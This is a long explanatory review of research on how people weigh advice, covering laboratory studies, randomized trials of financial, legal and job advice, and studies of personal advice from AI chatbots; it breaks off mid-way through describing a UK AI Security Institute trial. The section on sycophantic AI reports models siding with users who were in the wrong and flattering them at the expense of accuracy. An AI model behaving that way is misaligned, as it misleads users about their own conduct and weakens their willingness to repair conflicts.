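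However, having an opinion of one's own does seem to affect how people use advice. In three studies of calorie estimates, *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* reports that people used others' opinions less egocentrically, and more accurately, when they suspended their own judgment. Soll and Mannes found that people often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining two estimates from other people, although the feedback about past accuracy was identical in both cases.

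Discounting advice could also be a sensible habit that only looks like a mistake in the laboratory. Jaquiery, in the thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, argues that participants would earn more by trusting advisers more, but that too much trust can do serious harm outside the experiment. Advisers may want to sell something or have other interests of their own. Trouche and colleagues similarly suggest that people evolved to discount what others tell them unless they have reason to trust them.

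Jaquiery tested whether the adviser's motives matter by giving people advice about historical dates from two advisers. Participants read that one would always give the best advice it could and that the other might sometimes try to mislead them, but both advisers' answers were generated in the same way. Even when participants rated a piece of advice as honest, they gave it a weight of 0.67 if it came from the adviser described as always honest and 0.48 if it came from the other. The comparison used only 15 people, but an earlier study with the same design had the same result.

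This shows that suspicion reduces the weight people give to advice, but not that it causes the usual discounting. Zonca and colleagues told participants that their advisers were artificial and said nothing about motives, and people still discounted the advice. Participants may have brought a habit learned from other humans into the laboratory, but that explanation makes the theory hard to test. The experiments more directly support the simpler claim that people favour an estimate because they believe it is theirs.

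### From facts to personal decisions

Bailey and colleagues found that when the adviser was described neutrally, people moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with one correct answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones. The subjective questions included forecasts of coffee sales and ratings of doctors, which are very different from deciding whether to end a marriage, so the higher figure is weak evidence that people are especially open to advice about their own lives. Bailey and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lyn Van Swol in which people took less advice on a matter of personal taste than on a difficult factual question.

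Yaniv cites a 1989 review of genetic counselling by Seymour Kessler, which concerns a decision closer to those in Levitt's experiment. People's intentions before counselling were the best predictor of what they later decided about having children. Yaniv counts this as advice discounting, but genetic counsellors often try to inform people without recommending anything, so their clients may have had little advice to discount. In trials of personal advice from AI, by contrast, many people say they followed the advice.

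Laboratory experiments also omit much of what happens when people talk to an adviser. In 111 of the 129 datasets that Bailey and colleagues pooled, judge and adviser communicated only through a computer, and most experiments showed the judge a number without an argument for it. Trouche and colleagues cite several experiments in which people gave others' opinions more weight when they could exchange arguments. A friend who explains why a job is making someone ill may therefore have more influence than these averages suggest.

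The right weight for personal advice is also harder to determine. A woman thinking of leaving her partner knows far more about the relationship than her adviser does, and most of what the adviser knows comes from her. If their errors are independent and the adviser's error variance is three times hers, the best weight on the advice is 25%, so moving 37% of the way toward it would be too far. But their errors are unlikely to be independent. If she has mistaken her partner's depression for indifference, an adviser who hears only her account will probably make the same mistake. So giving personal advice little weight doesn't by itself show that someone is being egocentric.

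### Other people's experience as a guide

An adviser can also report how an experience went for somebody else. In 2009 Daniel Gilbert, Matthew Killingsworth and colleagues published two experiments on whether such reports help people predict their own feelings. In one, with 25 students, women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photograph and profile, while others saw only how much another woman, a stranger, had enjoyed a date with him. The women who saw the stranger's rating predicted their own enjoyment more accurately.

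The other experiment, with 88 students, tested a less pleasant event, being evaluated by a peer. Again, students predicted their feelings better when they knew how another student had reacted than when they had information about the event itself. Yet participants in both experiments, and people who judged the two methods without taking part, believed that information about the event was the better guide. People may therefore turn down a useful kind of advice because they trust their own imagination more.

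The students shared a university and the events lasted minutes, so a stranger's reaction was probably a better guide than it would be for a divorce or a new career. People who can report on those bigger decisions also chose to make them, so they may differ from the person asking. Their memories can mislead too, as with the Tongan men who thought they had risen in wealth and respect. A woman deciding whether to quit would do better to ask people who faced the same choice, both those who quit and those who stayed, how happy they are now than whether they think they chose well.

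## Do people prefer advice that agrees with them?

A woman who asks several friends whether to quit her job will probably get conflicting answers, and she may favor the friends who agree with her. She might give their advice more weight, consider them wiser, or go back to them next time. She might also become more confident without being more likely to be right. Researchers have tested each of these possibilities separately, mostly with much less personal questions.

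### Advice close to one's own view

Early experiments found that people give advice less weight the further it lies from their own estimate, which psychologists call the distance effect. In one, Yaniv sorted advice about historical dates into near, intermediate and far, and students gave the near advice the most weight and the far advice the least.

Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) suspected that such broad categories hid part of the pattern. In *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, they report six experiments with 344 students in total. In one, 27 students estimated the distances between European capitals, saw an estimate supposedly from an expert adviser, and answered again. A computer actually produced the advice by raising or lowering each student's own answer by 5% to 75%.

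When the advice was closest to their own answer, students left that answer unchanged about 80% of the time, so the weight they gave the advice started low. It rose steeply as the advice got further from their answer, then declined slowly. The researchers found the same pattern when students estimated calories or historical dates. People seem to treat very close advice as the same as their own answer, so they see no need to adjust.

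Distant advice can change people's answers more even when they give it less weight. A student who guesses 1,000 km might move 80 km toward advice of 1,200 km, a weight of 0.4, and 300 km toward advice of 2,000 km, a weight of 0.3. Schultze and colleagues found no sign that people barely move toward very distant advice, even when it was 150% above a student's estimate. An older theory of attitude change had predicted this. At least on factual questions, an adviser who disagrees sharply usually changes people's answers more than one who nearly agrees.

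Disagreeing with someone reduces an adviser's influence more when other advisers are available. Yaniv and Milyavsky (2007), in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, asked 170 students for the dates of 24 historical events, then showed them two, four or eight other students' estimates. The researchers compared the students' final answers with those that various simple rules would produce. When students saw four or eight opinions, their final answers best matched a rule that discards the one or two opinions furthest from the student's own and averages the rest.

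Suppose a student guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905, and four other people guess 1830, 1862, 1870 and 1898. If she discards the two guesses furthest from her own and averages the remaining three, including hers, she gets 1891. If she instead discards the highest and lowest of all five, she drops her own guess and 1830 and gets 1877, which is closer to the true date of 1869. The median of all five guesses, 1870, is closer still.

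The students' results were similar. Advice reduced their average error by 27% when they saw two opinions and by 33% when they saw eight. But with four or more opinions, they would have done better to take the median or discard the opinions furthest from the rest. They left about four in ten answers unchanged, although fewer than 5% of their first answers were correct.

### Judging the adviser by the advice

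People also judge an adviser's expertise by what the adviser recommends. For *Lay Evaluation of Financial Experts* (2016), Zaleskiewicz, Gasiorowska and colleagues asked 144 employed Polish adults to imagine a couple who rent a flat and consult a bank's adviser about a mortgage. Participants then rated the adviser's authority, a combination of expertise and trustworthiness, from 1 to 6.

| Adviser's recommendation | Average authority rating |
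| --- | --- |
| Keep renting | 2.85 |
| Wait six months | 3.44 |
| Take as small a loan as possible | 3.69 |
| Take a loan large enough for a flat and appliances | 3.59 |

The recommendation accounted for about 14% of the variation in ratings, while the adviser's experience (15 years or one) accounted for 6%.

Participants may have given these ratings because they thought a mortgage was a good idea, not because people respect advisers who tell them to act. The researchers examined this in two further experiments. In the last one, only people who already liked a financial product gave more authority to advisers who recommended it, while people who disliked it tended to favour advisers who said to reject it. Similarly, whether a friend who says "quit" seems wise or reckless may depend on whether the listener already wants to leave.

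People might have good reasons for their opinions, in which case an adviser who agrees is more likely to be right. Zaleskiewicz and Gasiorowska partly addressed this problem in *Tell Me What I Wanted to Hear* (2018) by manipulating some participants' opinions and measuring opinions that others already held. In both cases, participants gave more authority to experts who agreed with them. When their own opinions were not prominent, participants gave more authority to experts who agreed with social norms. When both their opinions and social norms were prominent, they judged experts by their own opinions.

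In a later paper, *Evaluating experts may serve psychological needs* (2020), Zaleskiewicz and Gasiorowska attribute this preference to self-esteem, to people's belief that they are less biased than others, and to the ease of processing advice they agree with. If self-esteem matters, the preference could be stronger for advice about marriage than for advice about a mortgage, though these experiments can't show that.

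### Choosing advisers who agree

People who think agreeing advisers are better might also seek them out, though most of the evidence concerns information rather than advisers. In 2009 William Hart and colleagues pooled 91 studies in which nearly 8,000 participants could choose between material that supported their views or behaviour and material that challenged it. On average, people preferred the supportive material by about a third of a standard deviation, a tendency called selective exposure. The preference was weaker when the view had little to do with people's values, and it reversed when the opposing material would help them achieve a current goal. A woman who needs to know whether she can afford to quit her job may therefore look for evidence that she can't.

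In *Exploring Social Metacognition*, Jaquiery (2021) asked participants to judge patterns of dots or estimate when historical events happened, with help from advisers. The advisers differed in how often they agreed with the participant or how often they were right. Jaquiery found moderate evidence that participants who never learned the correct answers took agreement as a sign of good advice and came to trust agreeing advisers more.

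Jaquiery then used the results to simulate groups of people who learn whom to trust. If everyone favours agreement, the groups can split into echo chambers, where people hear only their own opinions repeated. But the real participants varied a lot in how much they favoured agreement, and when the simulated people varied as much, echo chambers formed more slowly and opinions became less extreme. A moderate average preference for agreement therefore doesn't mean that most people will surround themselves with advisers who agree with them.

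### Confidence without accuracy

Schultze and colleagues also asked students how confident they were before and after seeing the advice. Advice close to a student's own answer seldom changed it but made the student more confident. In the experiment on European capitals, this gain in confidence disappeared once the advice differed from the student's answer by about 35–40%. The computer had based the advice on the students' own guesses, so close advice was no evidence that a guess was right, but the students didn't know that.

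In 2009, Ilan Yaniv, Shoham Choshen-Hillel and Maxim Milyavsky tested how seeing similar opinions affects accuracy. They gave people three other opinions, either drawn at random or chosen for being close to the person's own estimate. People who saw similar opinions were much more likely to keep their first answer. They also became more confident than people who saw random ones, but their final answers were less accurate.

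The earlier example of guessing the number of coins in a jar shows why. If four people's errors are independent and each person is typically off by 20 coins, the average of their guesses is typically off by only 10. But if a woman picks three people because their guesses nearly match hers, the average will also nearly match hers and will still typically be off by about 20. She therefore learns almost nothing about the jar from their agreement. Something similar happens when someone seeks advice about a divorce only from friends who already dislike the husband.

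### When agreement is good evidence

It can be reasonable to trust people who agree with you. A woman deciding whether to leave her partner can't check how often an adviser has been right about such questions, because nobody can look up the answers. But if her own judgment is usually right, a good adviser will tend to agree with her more often than a bad one, so agreement is some evidence that an adviser is good.

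Suppose she answers a series of yes-or-no questions and is right with probability p, while an adviser is right with probability q. If their errors are independent, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

chance of agreeing = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

If a person is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions, an adviser who is right about 80% will agree with her on 62% of them, and an adviser who guesses at random will agree on 50%. Suppose she initially thinks her adviser is equally likely to be either kind, and they then agree on eight of ten questions. That result is 3.2 times as likely with the good adviser, so she should now be about 76% sure that her adviser is good, even though she hasn't learned any of the correct answers.

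But the argument depends on her being right more often than not. If she is right only half the time, she will agree with every independent adviser half the time, however good the adviser is. Someone who is torn over a decision is close to this position, so agreement should tell her little about the adviser.

The adviser must also form opinions independently. She is right on 70% of questions, so even an adviser who is always right would agree with her only 70% of the time. An adviser who agrees with her 95% of the time over many questions is more likely copying or humouring her. One who always agrees is right as often as she is, and so adds nothing. Yet she would rank that adviser above the expert if she judged advisers by how often they agree with her.

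### How financial advisers respond

Advisers have a reason to agree with clients who mistake agreement for expertise. In 2012 Sendhil Mullainathan, Markus Noeth and Antoinette Schoar reported an audit study in which trained people posed as clients and took investment portfolios to financial advisers. Some portfolios reflected common mistakes, such as chasing funds that had recently done well. Another was sensible, with diversified holdings and low fees.

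The advisers often failed to correct the clients' mistakes, and they encouraged clients to chase past returns. But they also steered clients with the sensible portfolio toward actively managed funds with higher fees. This pattern fits the advisers' financial interests better than a simple wish to please, since they were more willing to go along with a mistake when it could earn them money and were willing to disagree with a good strategy that could not.

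### AI that takes the user's side

Even with no financial stake in a user's decision, an AI chatbot may be sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The tests date from 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

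The researchers then ran three experiments, with 2,405 people in the United States, to see how sycophancy affects users. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give these instructions in a preprint with the same title.

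Participants then rated how right they had been and how good the response was. They also said whether they should apologize, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. The table shows the estimated effect of approval rather than disapproval, in points on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Quality of the response | Likelihood of using the adviser again |
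| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, "human" or "AI" reply | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own dispute, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

The effects on people's judgments were smaller when they discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because their views were already firm. A warm, friendly tone made no clear difference to those judgments. In the second experiment, participants rated a reply lower when told it came from an AI rather than a person, but it influenced them just as much.

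These differences don't show how much of the effect came from flattery, because Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral version. They explain that participants often read "neutral" replies as quiet approval. Some of the gap probably arose because the disapproving AI made people more apologetic.

It's also unclear which version gave better advice in the live chats. For the imagined disputes, forum readers had at least agreed that the person was in the wrong. Nobody had judged the participants' own conflicts, which the researchers had chosen to be ambiguous, so some participants may have owed an apology and others may not have. The higher ratings for the approving AI show that people liked approval, but the live-chat ratings can't show how often they preferred the worse advice.

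### Three weeks with a sycophantic AI

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral AI. The researchers used GPT-4o for every version, and for the neutral one they added a second step that removed approving language from its replies. Their largest study randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no AI. The researchers asked those with an AI to hold 12 conversations with it over three weeks on topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, chosen because the user might be doing something unwise.

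People who used the sycophantic AI felt more understood by it, found it more helpful, and expressed stronger intentions to act on its advice than people who used the neutral one. They felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives. The gap between those two ratings was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. They were still less willing to ask the AI for personal advice than to ask friends and family, but the difference was smaller than in the neutral group.

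Repeated use can make an AI seem more useful. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with an AI over five days. How useful they found it and how close they felt to it depended more on repeated exposure than on whether it used personal information about them. The neutral group in the three-week study helps to separate the effect of repeated use from that of sycophancy.

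The sycophantic group was slightly less satisfied with real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but did not spend less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so the result needs replication before anyone relies on it. The comparison also doesn't show whether sycophancy lowered satisfaction or the neutral conversations raised it.

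In another of their studies, 592 people discussed a personal problem with one of the two AIs and then thought about raising it with someone close to them. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need slightly more effort to be understood, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. If people do skip such conversations, they may miss the disagreement a friend would have offered.

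A further experiment, with 1,099 people, tested whether a sycophantic AI turns users against the other person in a conflict. After one conversation, users of the sycophantic AI blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral AI did, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. This makes it more plausible that the disapproving AI accounts for part of the earlier results on apologies, but doesn't prove it, because blaming someone less is different from being willing to apologize to them.

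### What an immediate rating rewards

Immediate ratings, which people give when they read advice and before they see how it turns out, can favour a sycophantic adviser even when its advice is no better. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

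When 391 people rated the support they had received from a sycophantic or neutral AI, the sycophantic one scored much higher on care and validation but about the same on practical advice and new perspectives. Asking users about practical advice may therefore reward flattery less than asking about overall quality. But equal scores don't show that the advice was equally good, because users may not notice what a sycophantic adviser has left out. In the experiments on disputes, sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, yet participants rated them higher. A company that trains an AI on overall ratings like these could make it more sycophantic without intending to.

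The evidence of harm also relies heavily on what people say they will do. Cheng and colleagues asked participants whether they should apologize and how likely they were to use the AI again, but didn't measure whether they later did either. They also asked people in the imagined disputes to write to the other person, and 75% apologized or admitted fault after a disapproving reply from the AI, compared with 50% after an approving one. Writing a letter is closer to behaviour, but the recipient was imaginary and apologizing had no real consequences.

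In the three-week study, participants earned a $10 bonus for completing all 12 conversations, so their attendance is weak evidence of how often they would have chosen to return. Following up the people who discussed real conflicts would also have been difficult, because the researchers told them at the end that the AI's position had been assigned for the experiment and was not a real judgment of their behaviour. This may have led some of them to reconsider whether to apologize.

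## Are people better off when they are given expert advice?

Researchers have tested expert advice by offering it at random to some investors, jobseekers, students and people in legal disputes, then checking how everyone fared. This is a stronger test than asking whether people liked their adviser, because they can like an adviser whose advice didn't help them. Many of the offers had little or no detectable effect. The clearest gains went to people who learned something new or whose adviser did part of the work for them. Among jobseekers, the gain disappeared when too many people got similar advice.

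### Offered, accepted, followed

In 2009 one of Germany's largest brokerages offered free investment advice to about 8,000 randomly chosen clients. It e-mailed them and then phoned those who did not reply. Only about 5% accepted, or roughly 400 people (Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues, 2012, *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?*).

The advice was good by the standards of financial theory. A computer program designed each client a portfolio with a better balance of risk and return. The brokerage earned no commission on it and so had none of the sales incentives that lead some advisers to go along with clients' mistakes. *Good Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues, 2011), a summary of the study, reports that German shares made up 52% of these clients' portfolios and would have fallen to 31% if they had followed the advice.

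Most of the clients who accepted the offer of advice followed none of it. More than a third acted against it, buying securities that had not been recommended and selling ones they had been advised to keep. That may overstate how many rejected the advice, because these clients normally replaced about 70% of their portfolios every year, and some were probably trading as usual.

Unusually, researchers could calculate much of what would have happened if clients had chosen differently, because they knew which securities each client would have held by following the advice, and an ordinary client's trades barely affect market prices. Clients who followed the advice ended up with more efficient portfolios, and those who ignored it would have improved theirs even more by following it. But the calculation measures how much avoidable risk people took. It doesn't show that following the advice would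 have left them richer or less worried about money at the end of the study, which tracked them for up to ten months.

Clients who accepted the offer tended to be older, wealthier and more financially sophisticated, and were more often men. Those whose investments had done worst were less likely to accept, although they had more to gain.

The researchers could not determine why so few clients followed the advice. Doing so meant replacing about 75% of a portfolio on average, which some may have found too much trouble. Others may not have trusted the advice, or may have thought it no different from investment tips they could find elsewhere.

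### Help that people would have found anyway

An offer of help can also fail to make a difference because people who don't get it find similar help. Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, studied the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, an office run by law students under supervision. The students represented people in Massachusetts at hearings over unemployment benefits. This went well beyond advice, since they looked for witnesses, prepared the claimant and asked questions at the hearing.

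The office had more requests than it could handle, so it randomly chose which of 207 callers to offer a representative. It gave the others the phone numbers of other legal services. Of the callers offered a representative, 76% won their cases, compared with 72% of the others. Adjusted for the claimants' backgrounds, the difference has a 95% interval of −6 to 9 percentage points.

The offer slowed the cases down. Claimants with an offer waited an average of 53 days for a decision, compared with 37 days for the others. After adjustment, the typical delay was about 12 days. About a third of the office's clients had wrongly been refused benefits and would eventually win, so a delay probably meant they went longer without money they were owed. The delay mattered less for people whose employers were appealing against benefits already granted, because the state kept paying them in the meantime.

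Greiner and Pattanayak estimate that about 39% of the people who got no offer found help elsewhere. If everyone with an offer used it, the offer raised the share of people with help by only 61 percentage points. Dividing the difference in win rates by that increase suggests that having a representative raised the chance of winning by about 8 points. But the unadjusted interval runs from roughly −10 to 26 points, so the trial can't establish whether representation helped. The claimants may also have been unusually capable, or the hearings easy to manage alone.

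Many readers of early drafts told the researchers to compare people with and without representatives. The researchers refused because someone who keeps looking for a lawyer after being turned down probably differs from someone who gives up.

They also argue that the effect of an offer matters in its own right, because the offer is what a legal service controls. If only 3% of people accepted its offers, the service would do little good even if everyone who accepted won. And if 98% of the people it turned away found a lawyer elsewhere, the service might be more useful in another area of law.

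Two trials with tenants facing eviction in Massachusetts had very different results. In the first, legal aid lawyers offered some tenants full representation and referred others to a programme that provided a lawyer for the day. *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) found no statistically significant evidence that the offer of full representation helped. In the second trial, which took place in a district court, the same researchers found that about two-thirds of tenants offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about a third of those offered only limited help. The trials involved different courts, lawyers and ways of finding clients, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

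### Telling jobseekers something new

Even very cheap advice may help if it reaches people who need it. For *Learning about job search*, Altmann, Falk and colleagues (2018) randomly chose which of about 54,000 newly unemployed people in Germany to send a brochure. The brochure explained that the economy was recovering, that finding work gets harder the longer someone is unemployed, and that people should look for jobs in several ways. Each copy cost less than €1 to produce and post.

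The researchers used social security records, so they didn't lose track of people who would have ignored a survey. Their working paper, *Learning about Job Search* (2015), reports that people who were sent the brochure worked 1.2 to 1.4 more days over the following year and earned about €150 more. Most of these estimates were not clearly different from zero. Among people whose backgrounds suggested they would be out of work for a long time, those sent the brochure worked 4.7 more days and earned about €450 more, an increase of roughly 4%.

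Focusing on one group after a weak overall result can be misleading, because some group will usually do well by chance. But earlier research gave good reason to expect this group to benefit most, because it had linked long unemployment to misjudging one's chances and putting off the search. The result also held when the researchers used some participants to work out who was at risk and others to estimate the effect.

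Belot, Kircher and Muller (2019) tested more personal advice in *Providing Advice to Jobseekers at Low Cost*. They invited about 300 unemployed people in Edinburgh to look for jobs in a computer room once a week for 12 weeks. After three weeks, half of them could use a new version of the job search site. They entered the job they wanted, and the site listed occupations that people often moved to from that job and occupations that needed similar skills. Everyone in this group tried the new version at least once, and about half of the vacancies they saw came from it.

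People who received the suggestions got 44% more job interviews than the others, though the evidence that this was more than chance is weak. The gain came entirely from people who had been searching in a narrow range of occupations, whose interviews roughly doubled. People who already searched widely got no clear benefit, perhaps because they had already considered most of the suggestions.

But more interviews did not lead to more jobs. By the end, 22% of people with the new site had found work, compared with 28% of the others. The study was too small to show that the advice was harmful. Belot and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 3,800 people in each group to detect even a 44% rise in the rate at which people found jobs. Still, interviews for unfamiliar kinds of work may be less likely to lead to offers, and judging an adviser by interviews alone would miss this.

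The same researchers, Belot, Kircher and Muller, later tested automated suggestions on long-term unemployed people in the UK. *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice* reports positive effects on getting a stable job and on reaching a set level of earnings. These effects were statistically significant among people who searched on the site at least once. Looking only at those people is reasonable if nobody saw the suggestions before their first search, since the suggestions then could not have affected who searched.

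Some attempts to widen people's job searches have not worked. *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2023) cites a trial that encouraged jobseekers to use a private website offering personalized advice and had no effect on employment. It also cites evidence that forcing people to search more broadly may make them less likely to find work.

### Doing part of the work

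College advising shows how much the kind of help can matter. Andrew Barr and Benjamin Castleman studied Bottom Line, an American charity that offered advisers to randomly chosen students from low-income families. The advisers met students in person, helped them choose colleges and complete applications and financial aid forms, and continued to support many of them during college. The offer raised the share who earned a bachelor's degree within five years by roughly 8 percentage points.

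Kelli Bird, Castleman and colleagues tested a much lighter approach in *Nudging at Scale* (2021). Two campaigns messaged more than 800,000 students to encourage them to apply for financial aid. The researchers found no effect on whether students received aid or enrolled in college, even when the campaign gave them access to one-to-one advising.

One likely reason is that a reminder to apply for aid leaves the student to do the hard part. Many students may also have heard the same message at school. But the comparison can't show that personal contact made the difference, because Bottom Line's students had applied for help and got years of it, while the campaigns contacted a far broader group.

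Practical help made no clear difference at the benefit hearings, even though the law students did most of the work. It was also not always necessary, since the German brochure seems to have helped some people without anyone filling in a form for them. To help, an adviser has to change what people would otherwise have done, and the obstacle differs from case to case. A jobseeker who has never considered a suitable occupation may only need to hear about it, while an investor who already knows that shares are risky may need someone to rearrange the portfolio.

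### When one person's gain is another's loss

Suppose 200 people are looking for work in a town with 100 vacancies, so each has a 50% chance of finding a job. An adviser helps 100 of them write better applications. Of these, 55 find work, compared with 45 of the others. In a randomized trial, this would appear as a 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of getting a job. But the town still has 100 people in work, because the five extra jobs in the advised group would otherwise have gone to the others.

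Job advice can help some people get jobs that others would otherwise have got, which economists call displacement. Randomization doesn't prevent it, because the comparison group is worse off than it would have been without the trial. Researchers can measure displacement by giving advice to a larger share of people in some places than in others, and choosing at random who gets it within each place. Bruno Crépon and colleagues did this in France in a 2013 study, and found that a job placement programme reduced employment among jobseekers who were not in it. The harm was greatest where unemployment was high.

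Altmann and colleagues used the same approach in Denmark in 2019, with 92,098 people receiving unemployment benefits. All of them had to visit an official website at least once a week. The site showed one group the number of vacancies in their chosen occupations, suggested other occupations to a second group, and did both for a third. The comparison group saw only general information about the site. In 44 municipalities about 60% of jobseekers got advice, in another 44 about 90% did, and in ten nobody did.

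Across all areas, the advice seemed to have little effect. After a year, those who saw vacancy numbers had worked about 2% more hours than the comparison group, and the other two kinds of advice had no clear effect. But the results varied greatly with the share of jobseekers in an area who got advice, counting neighbouring municipalities. The table shows the extra hours worked in a year, relative to unadvised people in areas where at most half of jobseekers were advised. These figures combine the separate effects that Altmann and colleagues estimate.

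| What the website showed | Up to 50% advised | 50–75% advised | Over 75% advised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other occupations | +76 | +9 | +3 |
| Number of vacancies | +73 | +27 | +9 |
| Both | +52 | +10 | +5 |
| General information only | 0 | +7 | +15 |

The average was 779 hours, so either kind of advice on its own raised working hours by nearly 10% when few others had it. When most people had it, the gain almost disappeared. The researchers attribute this to people with similar profiles seeing similar advice and applying for the same jobs. Unlike in the French study, people without advice did not end up worse off. They may have gained slightly, because advised jobseekers were competing for other vacancies, but this gain is not clearly different from zero.

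Advising more people could therefore reduce the total benefit. The table implies that the average jobseeker, advised or not, works about 27 more hours in an area where 40% of jobseekers are advised, but only about 7 more where 90% are. Someone who evaluated the scheme on a small group would greatly overestimate the benefit of extending it to everyone.

The large gain in the first column calls for some caution. People who saw other occupations increased the share of applications they sent to those occupations by only 0.6 percentage points, from about 27%. It is hard to see how such a small shift could add 76 hours of work, although people may have made other applications that they did not register. The low-advice areas are also a small and particular part of Denmark. Since other municipalities advised at least 60% of jobseekers, an area could fall below half only if it included one of the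 ten where nobody was advised. However, jobseekers in these areas had done about as well as those elsewhere in the year before the trial.

Whether advice helps one person at another's expense depends on what the advice is about. An investor who spreads risk more widely takes nothing from other clients, but a student who wins a place at a selective college may take it from someone else. Personal advice may hurt someone close to the person advised, such as a partner they are advised to leave.

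### Money and happiness

The trials described so far mainly recorded earnings, jobs, portfolios, degrees and legal rulings. Most trials of expert advice did not measure happiness. Someone who works more hours because of advice may be happier, or may have taken a job they dislike. Levitt's coin-toss study measured happiness but involved no expert knowledge.

One exception is a British trial that Denise Howel, Suzanne Moffatt and colleagues published in 2019. They offered 381 people aged 60 or over in poor areas of north-east England a home visit from an adviser, who checked whether they were missing out on state benefits and helped them claim. Another 374 had to wait for theirs. Most of the first group saw an adviser, but only 22% gained any benefits, probably because many were already getting all they were entitled to. Two years later, quality of life was almost the same in both groups, at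 42.9 and 42.4 out of 57.

This trial is weak evidence against welfare advice. If the extra benefits had improved quality of life by two points for each person who received them, the average across everyone offered a visit would have risen by only about 0.4 points, which is well within the trial's 95% interval of −0.8 to 1.5.

An effect on happiness would be even harder to detect in the job trials. In Danish areas where few people were advised, advice on its own raised the share who found work within a year by about 4 percentage points. If each additional person who found work gained 0.6 points of life satisfaction, roughly the loss that German researchers associate with unemployment, the average would rise by only 0.024 points. Answers typically vary between people by about two points, so a survey would need around 100,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.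 To find out whether advice makes people happier, researchers would do better to study decisions that affect happiness more, or advice that changes what many people do.

The German brochure may also have affected people's mood directly, since it linked unemployment to poor health, unstable relationships and lower life satisfaction. This may have motivated some readers and frightened others, but social security records don't show either reaction.

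## What happens when people follow advice from AI?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran a trial of personal advice from chatbots. Unlike most trials of expert advice, it measured well-being. About three-quarters of the people who talked through a problem with a chatbot later said they had followed its advice. But two to three weeks after the conversation, they felt no better than people who had talked to the chatbot about a hobby.

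### How many people ask

On 29 November 2026 the *New York Times* reported on an internal OpenAI document, given to it by an employee, about what people use ChatGPT for. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of the report, *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, about 15% of conversations ask for life advice, and nearly half of those concern relationships and other problems between people. OpenAI has not published the 15% figure. Faisal adds that in data from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, about 6% of users sought personal guidance.

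An earlier count was much lower. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, in which only 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection. The internal document implies about 7% for interpersonal problems alone. Use may have grown, but the internal document also counts conversations rather than messages. The 2025 analysis had a separate category for practical guidance (28.8%), which could include much of what OpenAI's staff called life advice.

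Surveys suggest that many people act on advice from chatbots. Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) reports that in a poll for Uswitch, a British price-comparison service, 43% of UK adults said they had asked a chatbot about something personal, and 18% said they had acted on its personal advice without a second opinion. Among AI users, 23% said that wrong advice from a chatbot had caused them a real problem. In a UK poll by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, more than half of those who had consulted AI about their private lives or relationships rated its help above that of friends and family, according to Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*. Neither poll can show how the advice turned out, because respondents had to guess what would have happened without it.

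### The AI Security Institute's trial

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) first reported results for 2,302 UK adults who talked to GPT-4o in July 2025. A new version, dated 26 August 2026, covers 6,474 adults and two more models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3 Pro. Two Japanese articles summarize the new version's results: *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査* (山下, 2026) and *AIに人生相談した結果？* (ぱふぅ家のホームページ, 2026).

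Participants chose to discuss their health, career or relationships, and researchers randomly assigned them to one of nine groups. In eight groups, participants spent 20 minutes talking to an AI about a problem in the area they had chosen. The AI's instructions varied across these groups. Some emphasized safety, some asked for specific and practical suggestions, and some gave the AI personal information about the participant. The ninth group talked about a hobby or interest instead.

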